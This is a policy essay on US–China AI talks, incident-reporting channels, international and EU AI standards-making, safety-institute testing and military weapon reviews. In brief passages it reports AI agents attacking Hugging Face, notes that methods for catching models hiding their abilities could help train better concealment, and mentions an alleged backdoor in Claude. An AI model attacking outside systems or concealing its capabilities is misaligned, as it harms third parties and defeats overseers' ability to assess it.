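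In early October, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would classify AI risks, agree on rules for reporting incidents and bring more countries into the discussion. The rules would cover which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. The account had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators and to a core participant in the US–Chinese Track II talks.

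On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen. Their meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, energy and Iran, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

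Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next session as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place. The two countries did talk about AI in November, but there is no good public evidence that they held the planned session. The White House could argue that the Shenzhen conversation counts as the promised "exchange", but that conversation lasted an hour and also covered soybeans and oil, which would have left little time to define a serious AI incident.

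### Did the unofficial talks influence the official ones?

The official talks can't have resulted from the September proposals, because Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold them. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported preparations on 7 September, at about the time Sisson and Jiang published. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals. Earlier private briefings may have influenced the talks, but their content isn't public.

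Official pressure would also explain the promise on nuclear weapons. The United States had said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, and six months later Xi agreed. The unofficial dialogue was active throughout and may have helped Chinese officials see that they would give up little by making the promise, but nothing distinctive in the wording points to the experts.

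The incident channel is slightly better evidence of the scientists' influence. Two years earlier, the scientists in Venice had asked for incident reports as part of emergency agreements. But the US government proposed the channel after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the attack might have led officials to the same idea without any scientists. Jiang had asked for a military hotline, whereas Bessent, a finance minister, negotiated the incident channel with He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs.

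The choice of negotiators is an obstacle to expert influence. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI, while Washington divides the subject among the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and others. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with diplomatic skill and authority over national security. A proposal written for arms control officials may never reach the trade officials who are negotiating. Track II experts could fill some of the gap in knowledge if they were consulted.

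On this evidence, the talks helped to prepare people and ideas, but nobody has shown that they changed either government's decision. The agreed rules for reporting incidents would be a better test of the talks' influence. If the rules included unusual details from an earlier joint draft, the experts would have a much stronger claim to have shaped them.

### An unanswered phone

American attempts to reach Beijing in earlier crises have failed. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused calls from American officials. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach Chinese leaders after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials don't want to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That is far too slow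 for two programs that respond to each other within seconds.

The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on short technical messages that a duty officer may send without political approval, such as "we did not order this operation". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, suggested named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures. Sun argued that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, only to admit that both are vulnerable. But each government would still have to believe at least some of what the other tells it, and a state that had ordered an attack could send the same message to gain time.

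Lim and Kok add that the arrangement doesn't involve private companies, although they are likely to be the first to know when a model misbehaves. OpenAI, for instance, traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Until then, the US government couldn't have used a hotline to explain the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet understand it.

### Government lines and useful secrets

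Sceptics also suspect that participants repeat their government's position. Chinese scholars can't easily contradict Beijing in front of foreigners, and some Americans in such talks have worked in government or hope to do so again. Participants who only repeat official positions can still deliver a message, but agreement between them is weak evidence of what independent experts believe. Proposals that would restrict the author's own country are better evidence of independence. Sisson's rule would limit American cyber forces, and a shared definition of human control would leave China less room for its own interpretation. Even such proposals are not conclusive evidence, because governments sometimes use unofficial experts to try out ideas they can later disown.

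Talks can also give away useful knowledge. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in China, defends official dialogue partly because it helps Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Chinese officials can make the same argument about American vulnerabilities. Some safety knowledge is particularly awkward to share, because explaining how to catch a model hiding its abilities also helps anyone who wants to train a model to hide them better.

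Both governments have become more suspicious. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by collecting their output. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Tsinghua CISS reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the model. The centre fears that a cycle of such measures could undermine the official dialogue.

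The risk of a leak depends on the subject. Experts would have to be careful about comparing methods for detecting deception in unreleased models, but they can discuss how quickly a government should report an incident, or who should answer the phone, without describing any model.

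## How a technical standard is made and becomes binding

Experts in unofficial talks can agree on what "human control" means, but unlike standards committees, they have no procedure for making anyone use their definition. The main international standards committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. Its members are countries, each represented by a national body such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. Participating members must comment on drafts and vote, while observing members mainly follow the work.

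### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC have used a single edition of their rulebook, the Directives, since 5 October 2026 (Rossi 2026, *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*). The stages below come from that edition (ISO/IEC 2026).

| Stage | Who does the work | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or a closely linked outside organisation proposes a standard. Participating members normally vote for 12 weeks. | Two thirds of the votes, and experts from at least five participating members (four in small committees) |
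| Working draft | Experts in a working group write it | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment, normally for eight weeks | Consensus among participating members, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two voting tests |
| Publication | The central offices publish it | No technical changes after the enquiry, or a further round of approval |

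A single company cannot propose a standard or vote on one, but it can offer its employees to a national body as experts. This gives it a chance to write the text that everyone else will comment on.

The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, and the chair decides whether it exists. Persistent objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but their opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Consensus has a different meaning in the Geneva weapons talks, which helps explain why SC 42 has published dozens of standards while the diplomats have not finished one treaty. Another reason is that a country can usually ignore a published standard it dislikes.

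The normal periods for voting and comment add up to 32 weeks, and drafting takes much longer. Under the new rules, ISO and IEC cancel a project that isn't approved within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to 12 months. Thirty-six months is quick for a standard, but AI changes faster. At the slower of the growth rates that the UN panel cited, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about 35-fold in that time.

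### Counting the enquiry vote

An enquiry draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and nine against. Ten other national bodies also vote, eight for and two against. The draft passes the first test because 70% of the participating members voted for it. But it fails the second because 11 of the 40 total votes, or 27.5%, are negative.

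Changing one or two votes would reverse this result. If one country switched from no to yes, ten of the 40 votes would be negative, which is exactly a quarter and therefore low enough for approval. The draft would also pass if two of the countries voting no abstained instead, because abstentions aren't counted and nine negative votes out of 38 is 23.7%. The count would be the same if two of the countries voting no gave no technical reasons, since the Directives exclude such votes too.

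A country that objects on moral grounds therefore has to put its objection in technical terms. If it writes only that a system for recognising faces in crowds should not exist, the committee's leaders can question whether that is a technical comment, and the ISO or IEC management board decides if they can't agree. The country has a better chance if it points out that the draft has no test for false matches.

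A multinational company can have staff on many countries' national committees, each of which has its own vote. In the example, persuading one of those committees would be enough.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management standard, so it describes how an organisation should run its AI work. A company that wants a certificate must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people and society, decide how to deal with them, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, covering subjects such as data quality and how people report concerns, and a company can leave one out if it gives a reason. An outside auditor then checks that the company does all this.

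ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum for how well an AI system has to work. It contains nothing like the two-second limit for stopping an autonomous weapon in the illustrative standard. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications, and one program wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants while the other rejects 20%. Both companies could be certified if each had set its own error limit, measured its errors, considered the people affected and recorded what it decided to do.

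Such a standard still has some value. A company that has to record its error rate can't easily claim later that it didn't know the rate, and an auditor or a court can read the record. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Customers can learn from it that the company has a system for managing AI risks, but very little about whether the risks of a particular Claude model are acceptable.

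### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. If a hospital requires bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard is compulsory for every company that wants the work. Large buyers can spread a standard this way without legislation.

Insurers can also push customers to follow a standard by charging more, or refusing cover, if they don't. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. AI insurers have far fewer past claims to learn from than those fire insurers had, so any discount they give a certified company is still mostly based on a guess about whether certification reduces losses.

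Legislators can also refer to a standard in a law. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, let companies defend themselves against an accusation by following ISO/IEC 42001 or a framework from the US standards agency NIST. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to a company that substantially follows a recognised framework and discovers its own violation through an internal review. Neither law requires companies to adopt a standard, but their lawyers will probably advise them to.

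The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aims. In 2002, a voluntary standard helped to overturn a European Union law under this agreement. The law reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. Peru complained, citing an international food standard that let other species use the name with a qualifying word such as "Peruvian", and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in Peru's favour.

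To have this status, an international standard should be developed through a process that follows six principles, including openness, impartiality and attention to the needs of developing countries. The Directives exist partly to protect that status. However, the trade rules have become harder to enforce because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

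### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

The EU has the most developed system for giving standards legal effect. Its 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The requirements are broad. For instance, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable".

The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards that supply the detail. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, began work in 2021. National bodies vote on each standard. The Commission then checks it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, officials presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Such a standard is called a harmonised standard.

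A company may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the law. But most companies will find it cheaper to follow the standard, because they then start with the presumption that they comply and don't have to persuade a regulator that their own method is good enough.

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this role, though it had seemed an obvious candidate because the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said its review had found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in their overall aims. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which includes a company's risk of missing its own goals, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and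 severity of harm. A company could therefore manage the risks to its own goals very well and still leave its customers exposed to harm. BSI (2026) pointed out a more practical gap, that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide the strategy for legal compliance that the Act demands.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. A trading partner might ask, as Peru did over sardines, why Europe didn't use the international standard. Europe can point to the Commission's finding, because the trade agreement lets governments depart from an international standard that doesn't suit their aims.

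### Europe's late standards

By early December 2026, EN 18286 was the clearest success of this programme. It went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). National bodies approved it in June 2026, and in July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission had published the reference. Companies could then use the standard, which previously had no legal force, to help show compliance with the Act.

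Most of the other standards are late. The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay partly to JTC 21's unusual size and its members' very different backgrounds, which slow consensus. He also said the Commission was asking for standards in areas where engineers had no established practice to write down.

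In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters thought the shortcut would seriously harm standardisation. Supporters replied that the public could still comment before the final vote.

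The first standard to be finished describes how a company should organise its work. Standards on trustworthiness and bias are harder to write because experts have to decide what to measure and how much error to tolerate.

The delay in preparing standards led to a change in the law. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the regulation's preamble (European Union, 2026), companies faced an unexpectedly heavy burden partly because of "the delayed preparation of standards" and partly because governments were slow to set up their own supervision.

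| AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The new dates come from *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the rules for high-risk AI excessive, complained that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time" (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). People who think the rules are necessary object to the delay itself, because someone whose job application goes through a biased program will wait 16 months longer for the protection the Act promised.

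If a committee is slow to produce standards, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as harmonised standards. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to do this but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Unless the Commission steps in, a private committee that misses its deadlines can in effect postpone a law passed by an elected parliament.

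### IEEE and NIST

IEEE, the engineers' association, lets individuals take part in many of its projects, so a person can vote on a draft without a national body's support. To pass, a draft needs yes votes from at least 75% of those voting yes or no. The earlier example would fail here too, because 29 of 40 votes is only 72.5%. IEEE began working on ethics and AI early. Its standard IEEE 7000 describes how engineers can identify the values of the people a system will affect and turn them into design requirements. Individual membership makes it easier for critics with no institution behind them to take part. But engineers who vote as individuals still have employers, and a company can encourage many of its staff to join.

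The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST held workshops and invited comments on several drafts, but it decided what to publish. This lets NIST act quickly but leaves the framework vulnerable to a change of government. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A government would have to win a vote to make such a change to ISO/IEC 42001.

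| Maker | Who decides | Access to the text |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | Mostly for sale |
| JTC 21 | National bodies in Europe, then the Commission on legal effect | For sale, with a right of access once it is part of EU law |
| IEEE | Individuals in many projects, companies in others | Its main AI ethics standards are free |
| NIST | The agency, after public comment | Free |

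States also compete to get their own technology and preferences into these texts, and the armed forces have separate standards.

### Who is in the room

It is hard to find out who writes Europe's AI standards. The Commission has access to JTC 21's online list of members, but the list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, a code of conduct forbids them to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Working documents are confidential. Until drafts began to come out for public comment, according to a contributor to the AI Standards Hub, following the work required insider access or piecing together fragments of minutes.

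The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count the experts on three national committees that feed into this work. Euronews (2025) reports that 56% of the experts in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests. Britain has left the EU, but BSI still votes in CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission responded by citing a March 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups. It said civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in that survey. The two counts don't contradict each other, because they cover different groups. But the survey's results are on a platform that only participants can use, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as "independent". That category might include consultants with clients in the industry, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory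 wants consultants to name their clients.

Numbers are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European trade union confederation, ETUC, leads a group on inclusiveness. The environmental group ECOS appears to follow the AI work without taking an active part. The EU pays for much of this involvement. Its average annual grants are about €1.4 million for ANEC, €0.8 million for ECOS, €0.4 million for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The total, roughly €4.2 million a year, has to cover every subject from toys to AI. A large technology company, by contrast, can afford to send several people to meetings for years. None of the four organisations has a vote on the finished standard.

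Developing countries face the same problem on a larger scale. Any full member of ISO can join SC 42 as a participating member, with a vote equal to that of the United States. But about 40 countries, nearly all of them small or poor, have a cheaper form of ISO membership that normally carries no vote. Even a full member has to find experts who can read long English drafts and spend working hours on them without pay from ISO. A country that joins only for the enquiry vote can vote against a text, but by then others have chosen its structure and definitions. The standard may still apply there later through trade rules or a foreign customer's contract.

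### Are engineers making political decisions?

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making under the AI Act would take place. Critics have since developed the objection along these lines:

1. The Act uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", which don't tell an engineer what to build.
2. Turning them into a test means deciding whose interests count for how much.
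3. Standards committees make that decision in private, and nobody elected their members.
4. The result has legal effect.

The second step is the important one, and this example shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose a program screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The program shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both.

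| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the group on the shortlist | 45% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 89% | 67% |

The program has the same error rates for both groups, but the share of group B applicants who reach an interview is about half the other group's. An employer might also complain that a shortlisted applicant from group B is less likely to be qualified. When the groups differ like this, no imperfect program can satisfy all three measures. A committee can prove this mathematically, but it can't use mathematics to decide which measure to put in the standard.

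Defenders of the system reply that elected politicians chose it and kept control. The Commission writes the request, sends observers to the meetings and can refuse to publish the reference. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The European Parliament and member states can object after publication, and anyone can comment during the public enquiry. These are real safeguards, but the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text matches the law and the drafters followed the proper procedure, and a choice between two measures of fairness can easily pass as technical content.

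Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against banning company engineers, but not against publishing who employs them, which Corporate Europe Observatory also requested. In response to that request, the Commission mentioned privacy, copyright and the possible effect on how CEN and CENELEC earn their money.

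The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied, and in April 2026 she asked to explore whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness (Anjinho, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, and ruled in 2024 that the public interest in free access to the law overrides the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request once the Official Journal has cited them, but not the drafts or minutes, so citizens gain the right to read a standard for free only after its content has been decided. Meanwhile, DIN (2026) sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80.

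If standards writers try to avoid political decisions by describing only a process, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, the company that sells the AI decides what error is acceptable, which is hardly more democratic. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, conceded that focusing on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A system could carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, and still be biased.

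It would be better if legislators chose the measure and the limit, at least where people's rights are at stake, and engineers wrote the test. A parliament can decide how many qualified applicants a program may wrongly reject, while engineers are good at deciding how many trials a test needs or what data it should use. But legislators often write "appropriate" because they couldn't agree on a number, and a committee of engineers then has to decide what it means.

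## Standards between rival states and for military systems

American and Chinese engineers sit on the same international committees for AI standards. Some people see these standards as common ground, because both countries benefit from tests and terms that mean the same thing everywhere. Others see a contest, because the country whose design becomes the standard gains markets and influence, while its rivals have to change their products.

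### The case for common ground

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argued that standards could spread safety norms around the world. Bodies such as ISO already have procedures for reaching expert agreement and spreading the results, so governments would not have to design a new institution. Rival states could then base agreements on shared definitions and measurements, as states had done when they agreed to limit nuclear tests. By publicly committing to a standard, a laboratory could also give outsiders some information about its precautions without publishing its research.

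Companies sometimes pay to follow voluntary rules. Certifying one site under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000, yet organisations in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates in 2017. Cihon admitted that this widespread adoption had not solved the larger environmental problems.

Cihon also distinguished between network standards and enforced standards, which helps to explain why people view the same committees so differently. Companies follow a network standard, such as the one for Wi-Fi, because it is more useful when others follow it too. An enforced standard burdens a company mostly for the benefit of others, so someone has to check that the company complies.

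Suppose two countries have each written a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies work together. If both use the same protocol, the country that wrote it gains 10 and the other gains 6. If each keeps its own, both gain 3. They both want a common protocol and have no reason to abandon it later, but they will argue over whose to use.

Now suppose a safety test costs the country that runs it 4 and brings each country a benefit of 3. If both run the test, each ends up with 2, compared with 0 if neither does. But a country gains 1 by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on the wording of a safety test than on a protocol, but harder to make each other use the test than the protocol.

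Companies that own patents needed for a network standard can collect royalties from everyone who uses it, so the sums at stake can be large. Cihon cites an estimate that the American firm Qualcomm held about 15% of the patents in 5G mobile telephony and Chinese companies about 10%. He thought the incentives might be weaker in AI but expected AI standards to become more politicised over time.

### How the case has held up

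The best evidence for Cihon's view is ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risks. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in 2024, and Chinese experts drew on it for a national standard, GB/T 46347, published in October 2025. SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, suggests in *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) that European companies preparing for the AI Act may already do much of what the Chinese standard asks.

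The rules differ despite their shared source. The Chinese standard has its own grading system, and its list of risks includes "information cocoons", in which people see only content that matches their interests. Two companies could follow the same risk-management steps and still disagree about what the risks are.

Cihon was right to worry about research laboratories. In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that contributes to SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Cihon thought a standard for safety in basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still cited Cihon's finding that international work concentrated on market efficiency and ethics. ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies organise their AI work, but it doesn't specify when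 a laboratory should stop training a dangerous model.

Little evidence supports the hope that standards would build trust between rivals. American and Chinese experts kept meeting in SC 42 while their governments imposed export controls on each other and exchanged accusations of theft and backdoors. It is useful that the meetings continued, but nobody has shown that they reduced the distrust.

### China's strategy and its results

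China takes part in more standards work than it used to. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that China sat on 465 ISO technical committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, the third-highest total, after Britain and Germany. Chinese nationals also headed ISO, IEC and ITU at various times between 2015 and 2022.

SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts more than 100 Chinese experts in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. They lead two of its five working groups, on data and on computational methods, and had led the writing of six published documents by December 2025. Two of the six are technical reports, which contain no requirements, and two are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC often use when a subject is still developing.

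Such counts measure activity better than control. A working group's leader can't outvote the national bodies, and SC 42 has published dozens of other documents. A post can also be hard to assign to one side. The United States runs SC 42's secretariat, which nominates the chair, but the first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei. CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022) described China's gains in ISO as "small but growing".

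Proposals are an even weaker measure, as two cases at ITU show. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards to ITU, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. That year Huawei proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. European and American opponents said it would give governments more control over users, and ITU did not adopt it. ITU still matters for AI because its committees have published more than 150 AI-related standards, according to Tech Policy Press.

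China takes part in international standards work while also promoting its own standards. The government's July 2025 action plan on AI governance supported work in ITU, ISO and IEC (ANSI, 2025) and sought a "common understanding of standards and norms" (quoted in Just Security). In April 2026 officials from three government departments met companies and researchers in Beijing because Chinese AI firms selling abroad were struggling to meet international standards. These firms have a commercial reason to want common rules.

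In June 2026 a senior official of China's industry ministry asked experts on AI agents to align with international standards and to promote Chinese standards globally, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The experts were reviewing a Chinese series of documents on connecting agents from different organisations. In network standards of this kind, the first widely used design has an advantage. The series is formally guidance, but SESEC warns that such documents increasingly become national standards and may later determine who can sell in China.

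Most Chinese work on AI standards is domestic. By December 2025 the country's AI programme included 344 national and industry standards, compared with 11 international documents that its experts had led or were leading. Domestic and international standards can also differ in content. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud contribute to a China-led international specification on the risks of generative AI. They planned to reuse its framework in a domestic version but replace much of the technical content, and many Chinese experts wanted to publish the domestic version first.

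China's experts don't always agree. SESEC says the committee that mirrors SC 42 may compete with a newer one under the industry ministry. Within the mirror committee, a draft on a common way to program different AI chips drew mostly negative feedback because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements.

### What the United States wants from standards

The American government has less control than China's over the people it would need for a standards strategy. The Standardisation Administration of China, a government agency, represents China in ISO and IEC, and the industry ministry represents it in ITU, as Clingendael explains. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, represents the United States in ISO, and American companies decide whether to send engineers.

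The White House's July 2025 AI plan nevertheless treats standards bodies as places to compete. It calls for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to ANSI (2025). In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to strengthen American leadership in international bodies. Both governments are therefore trying to influence the same network standard.

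American efforts to contain China have sometimes weakened this strategy. After the government put Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019, some American engineers feared that discussing technology in a meeting with Huawei staff would break the law. They held back, and for a while Huawei's engineers faced less opposition in those meetings. The Commerce Department made an exception for standards work in June 2020 and widened it in 2022.

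Some of the system's weaknesses are unrelated to China. The United States Studies Centre found long-standing structural shortcomings at ISO and IEC, as well as attempts by states to influence the two bodies. There is good evidence that China has gained posts and experience, but little public evidence that a Chinese-led AI standard has won Chinese companies large markets or removed a safety requirement.

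### The network of government institutes

Governments also develop AI tests together outside the standards bodies, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but China is not a member. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its founding mission statement (2024) described them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

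The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model. American, British and Singaporean testers compared results on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and then AI agents.

Joint tests are needed because small differences in method can greatly change a result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous hacking task on each independent attempt. One institute gives it a single attempt and reports a success rate of 10%. Another allows ten attempts and reports 65%, the chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the percentages would think the institutes had tested different models.

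In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice and presented it in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records, but not what a government should do about a dangerous result.

By then the network had dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced after a meeting in San Diego that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes in 2025. The new name describes a narrower task, which may make it easier for the American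 government to stay, because measuring a model doesn't commit a government to restricting it.

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing institutions such as Tsinghua University. Chinese researchers presented it in Paris in February 2025 as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. If the network's members proposed their guidance as a standard in SC 42, Chinese experts could comment on the text and China could vote on it.

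### Why the EU AI Act leaves out the military

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers considered the law of war a more suitable framework for military AI. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a border police force, the Act covers it because of its police use.

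As a result, Europe's harmonised standards on accuracy or bias won't bind an army that buys a purely military system. A defence ministry can still write a civilian standard into a contract. Cihon describes how Pentagon project managers do this with international software engineering standards, after removing the parts that don't fit. Chinese assessors plan to try out GB/T 46347 in the defence industry, so a document that traces back to an ISO committee may influence how Chinese weapons makers manage AI.

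### Reviews, tests and certificates for weapons

The main international duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

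Article 36 doesn't specify a test method or require states to publish their conclusions, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. Lawyers also depend on engineers, because they can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it fails in the conditions where an army will use it.

The United States has a more detailed rule, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, development, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must test them under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets or intended environment can require new approval.

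The directive has large exceptions. A ship's automatic missile defence doesn't need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it doesn't select people as targets. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had been required to go through the review by 2019. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the review has taken place, or whether it has improved or stopped any weapon.

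On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the rules within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. CSIS wants the definition to include the whole chain of software that finds a target and directs an attack. A contributor to Just Security would tighten the existing terms without an overhaul, because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons. Rival armies could easily confuse such terms too, if specialists within one country do.

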